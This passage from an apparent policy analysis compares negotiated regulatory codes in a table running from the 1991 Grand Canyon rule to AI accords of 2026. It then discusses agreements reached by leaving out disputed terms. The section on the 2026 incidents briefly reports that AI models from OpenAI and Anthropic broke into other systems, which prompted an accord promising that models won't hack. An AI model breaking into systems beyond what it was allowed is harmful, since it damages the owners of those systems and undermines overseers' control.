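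| EU disinformation code, 2022 | New EU law on platforms | Each company picks its commitments | Signatories | Agreed; some companies later cut their commitments | Detailed but optional |
| Grand Canyon rule, 1991 | EPA's own rule | Both sides agree | The two sides, with the EPA's help | Agreed; outsiders sued and lost | Strict and binding |
| Student-loan forgiveness, 2025 | Department's own rule | Unanimity | Education Department | No consensus | Binding rule |
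| Graduate loans, 2025 | Department's own rule, without its concessions | Unanimity | Education Department | Agreed; a court blocked part | Binding rule |
| Australian storage code, 2023 | Regulator's standard | Regulator decides | Trade associations | Rejected and replaced | Too weak for the regulator |
| California privacy law, 2018 | Ballot initiative | Legislators vote | Legislators, after a deal with the initiative's sponsor | Passed | Binding, with few private lawsuits |
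| Colorado AI law, 2026 | Existing law | Unanimity, according to the governor | Private working group | Legislators largely adopted it | Binding, but narrower than the old law |
| British copyright talks, 2023–24 | Law that might favour either side | Both sides agree | Not public | Deadlock | None |
| Do Not Track, 2011–19 | No rule | Disputed form of consensus | Working group | Deadlock | Never widely adopted |
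| Mobile apps, 2013 | Mostly no rule | Undefined consensus | Participants | Agreed; little known use | Specific, but only on disclosure |
| Facial recognition, 2016 | Mostly no rule | Consensus | Participants | Agreed after consumer groups left | Weak |
| Drones, 2016 | Mostly no privacy rule | Consensus | Participants | Agreed; some groups withheld support | Modest, with broad exceptions |
| Seoul promises, 2024 | No new rule | Each company signs | Not clear | 16 companies, later 20 | Modest, with one firm date |
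| White House accord, 2026 | No new rule | Each company signs | Not clear | Six companies signed | Weak |
| Paris Call, 2026 | No new rule | Each signatory decides | Not clear | Six countries and ten companies signed | Broad but unenforced |
| Dumfries House Principles, 2026 | No new rule | Not clear | Accounts differ | Published | Weak |

Parties reached agreement both with and without a legal rule as the fallback, but every agreement reached without one is weak, narrow or unenforced. A law, a regulator or a ballot measure backed all the demanding ones. This fits the earlier bargaining example, in which two sides that both expect no law can still agree, but only on a lenient code. However, a statute also supplies some of a code's content, so the threat of a worse fallback can't account for all the stricter texts.

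These cases can't show how much any one condition matters. Six conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 64 ways, and the table has only 18 rows. The conditions also tend to occur together. The Grand Canyon talks had only two sides, a fallback both disliked, issues to trade, and emissions that anyone with the right instruments could measure, so their success can't be credited to any one condition.

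The cases are also not a random sample. Many are well documented because they were important or ended in a public quarrel, and talks that collapsed before anyone announced them don't appear at all. Hindsight distorts judgments of these conditions, as it does judgments of the parties' expectations, because a deadline looks firmer if the parties met it than if they missed it. A better test would follow every code that a set of governments proposed over, say, ten years and rate the conditions before the talks began.

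### Agreement by leaving things out

Negotiators can also reach consensus by removing whatever they disagree about. Suppose developers already follow six of a draft's ten clauses and oppose the other four. If negotiators delete those four, every developer can sign the text without changing how they work. Coglianese calls this the lowest-common-denominator problem.

The facial-recognition guidelines came close to this, because they left out consent, the main subject of the dispute. The mobile-app code avoided a similar argument by covering what companies must disclose but not what they may collect. The Grand Canyon agreement, by contrast, kept the disputed terms in the text. The owners accepted a deeper cut than the EPA had proposed, and the environmental groups accepted a much longer averaging period.

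One way to tell the two apart is to list each side's main demands at the start and check which ones survive in a form that still places a burden on somebody. The GPAI Code would get a mixed result. The drafters kept outside evaluation, which is burdensome, but added exceptions, and they moved discrimination off the compulsory list.

Leaving out a disputed term can still be sensible. If companies and consumer groups agree on data security but not on consent, adopting a security rule now may protect people while legislators deal with consent, as long as the legislators don't treat the whole subject as settled.

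### Did the incidents of 2026 change the terms?

After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their models' break-ins in July, developers signed the White House accord and the Paris Call and took part in the Dumfries House talks, all within twelve weeks between September and December. The GPAI Code had taken much longer, so the incidents may well have made companies quicker to agree. But the later texts were also much shorter, and short texts take less time to negotiate.

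The EU code on AI-generated content gained far more signatories than any of the later texts, even though its drafting began eight months before the disclosures and its subject has little to do with hacking. A legal duty that is about to apply can evidently attract many signatories without a crisis.

There is less evidence that developers accepted stricter terms. The accord's promise that models won't hack into other systems was a direct response to the incidents, but it added little to the companies' obligations, since breaking into someone's computers is generally illegal already. The accord's outside auditor is a more substantial commitment, but Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had accepted outside evaluation a year earlier when they signed the GPAI Code's safety chapter, which is backed by a regulator.

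Meta had refused the GPAI Code but then signed an accord that included an outside auditor. The incidents, one of which was Meta's own, may have made it more willing to accept scrutiny. But Meta can choose the auditor itself, and in September it still hadn't signed the GPAI Code.

A clearer sign of change would be a developer accepting a specific term it had publicly refused before July, such as a shared limit on risk or an auditor it didn't choose. The accord and the Paris Call contain neither. The outside evaluation partnerships due by 31 December 2026 could provide better evidence, depending on what access the evaluators get.
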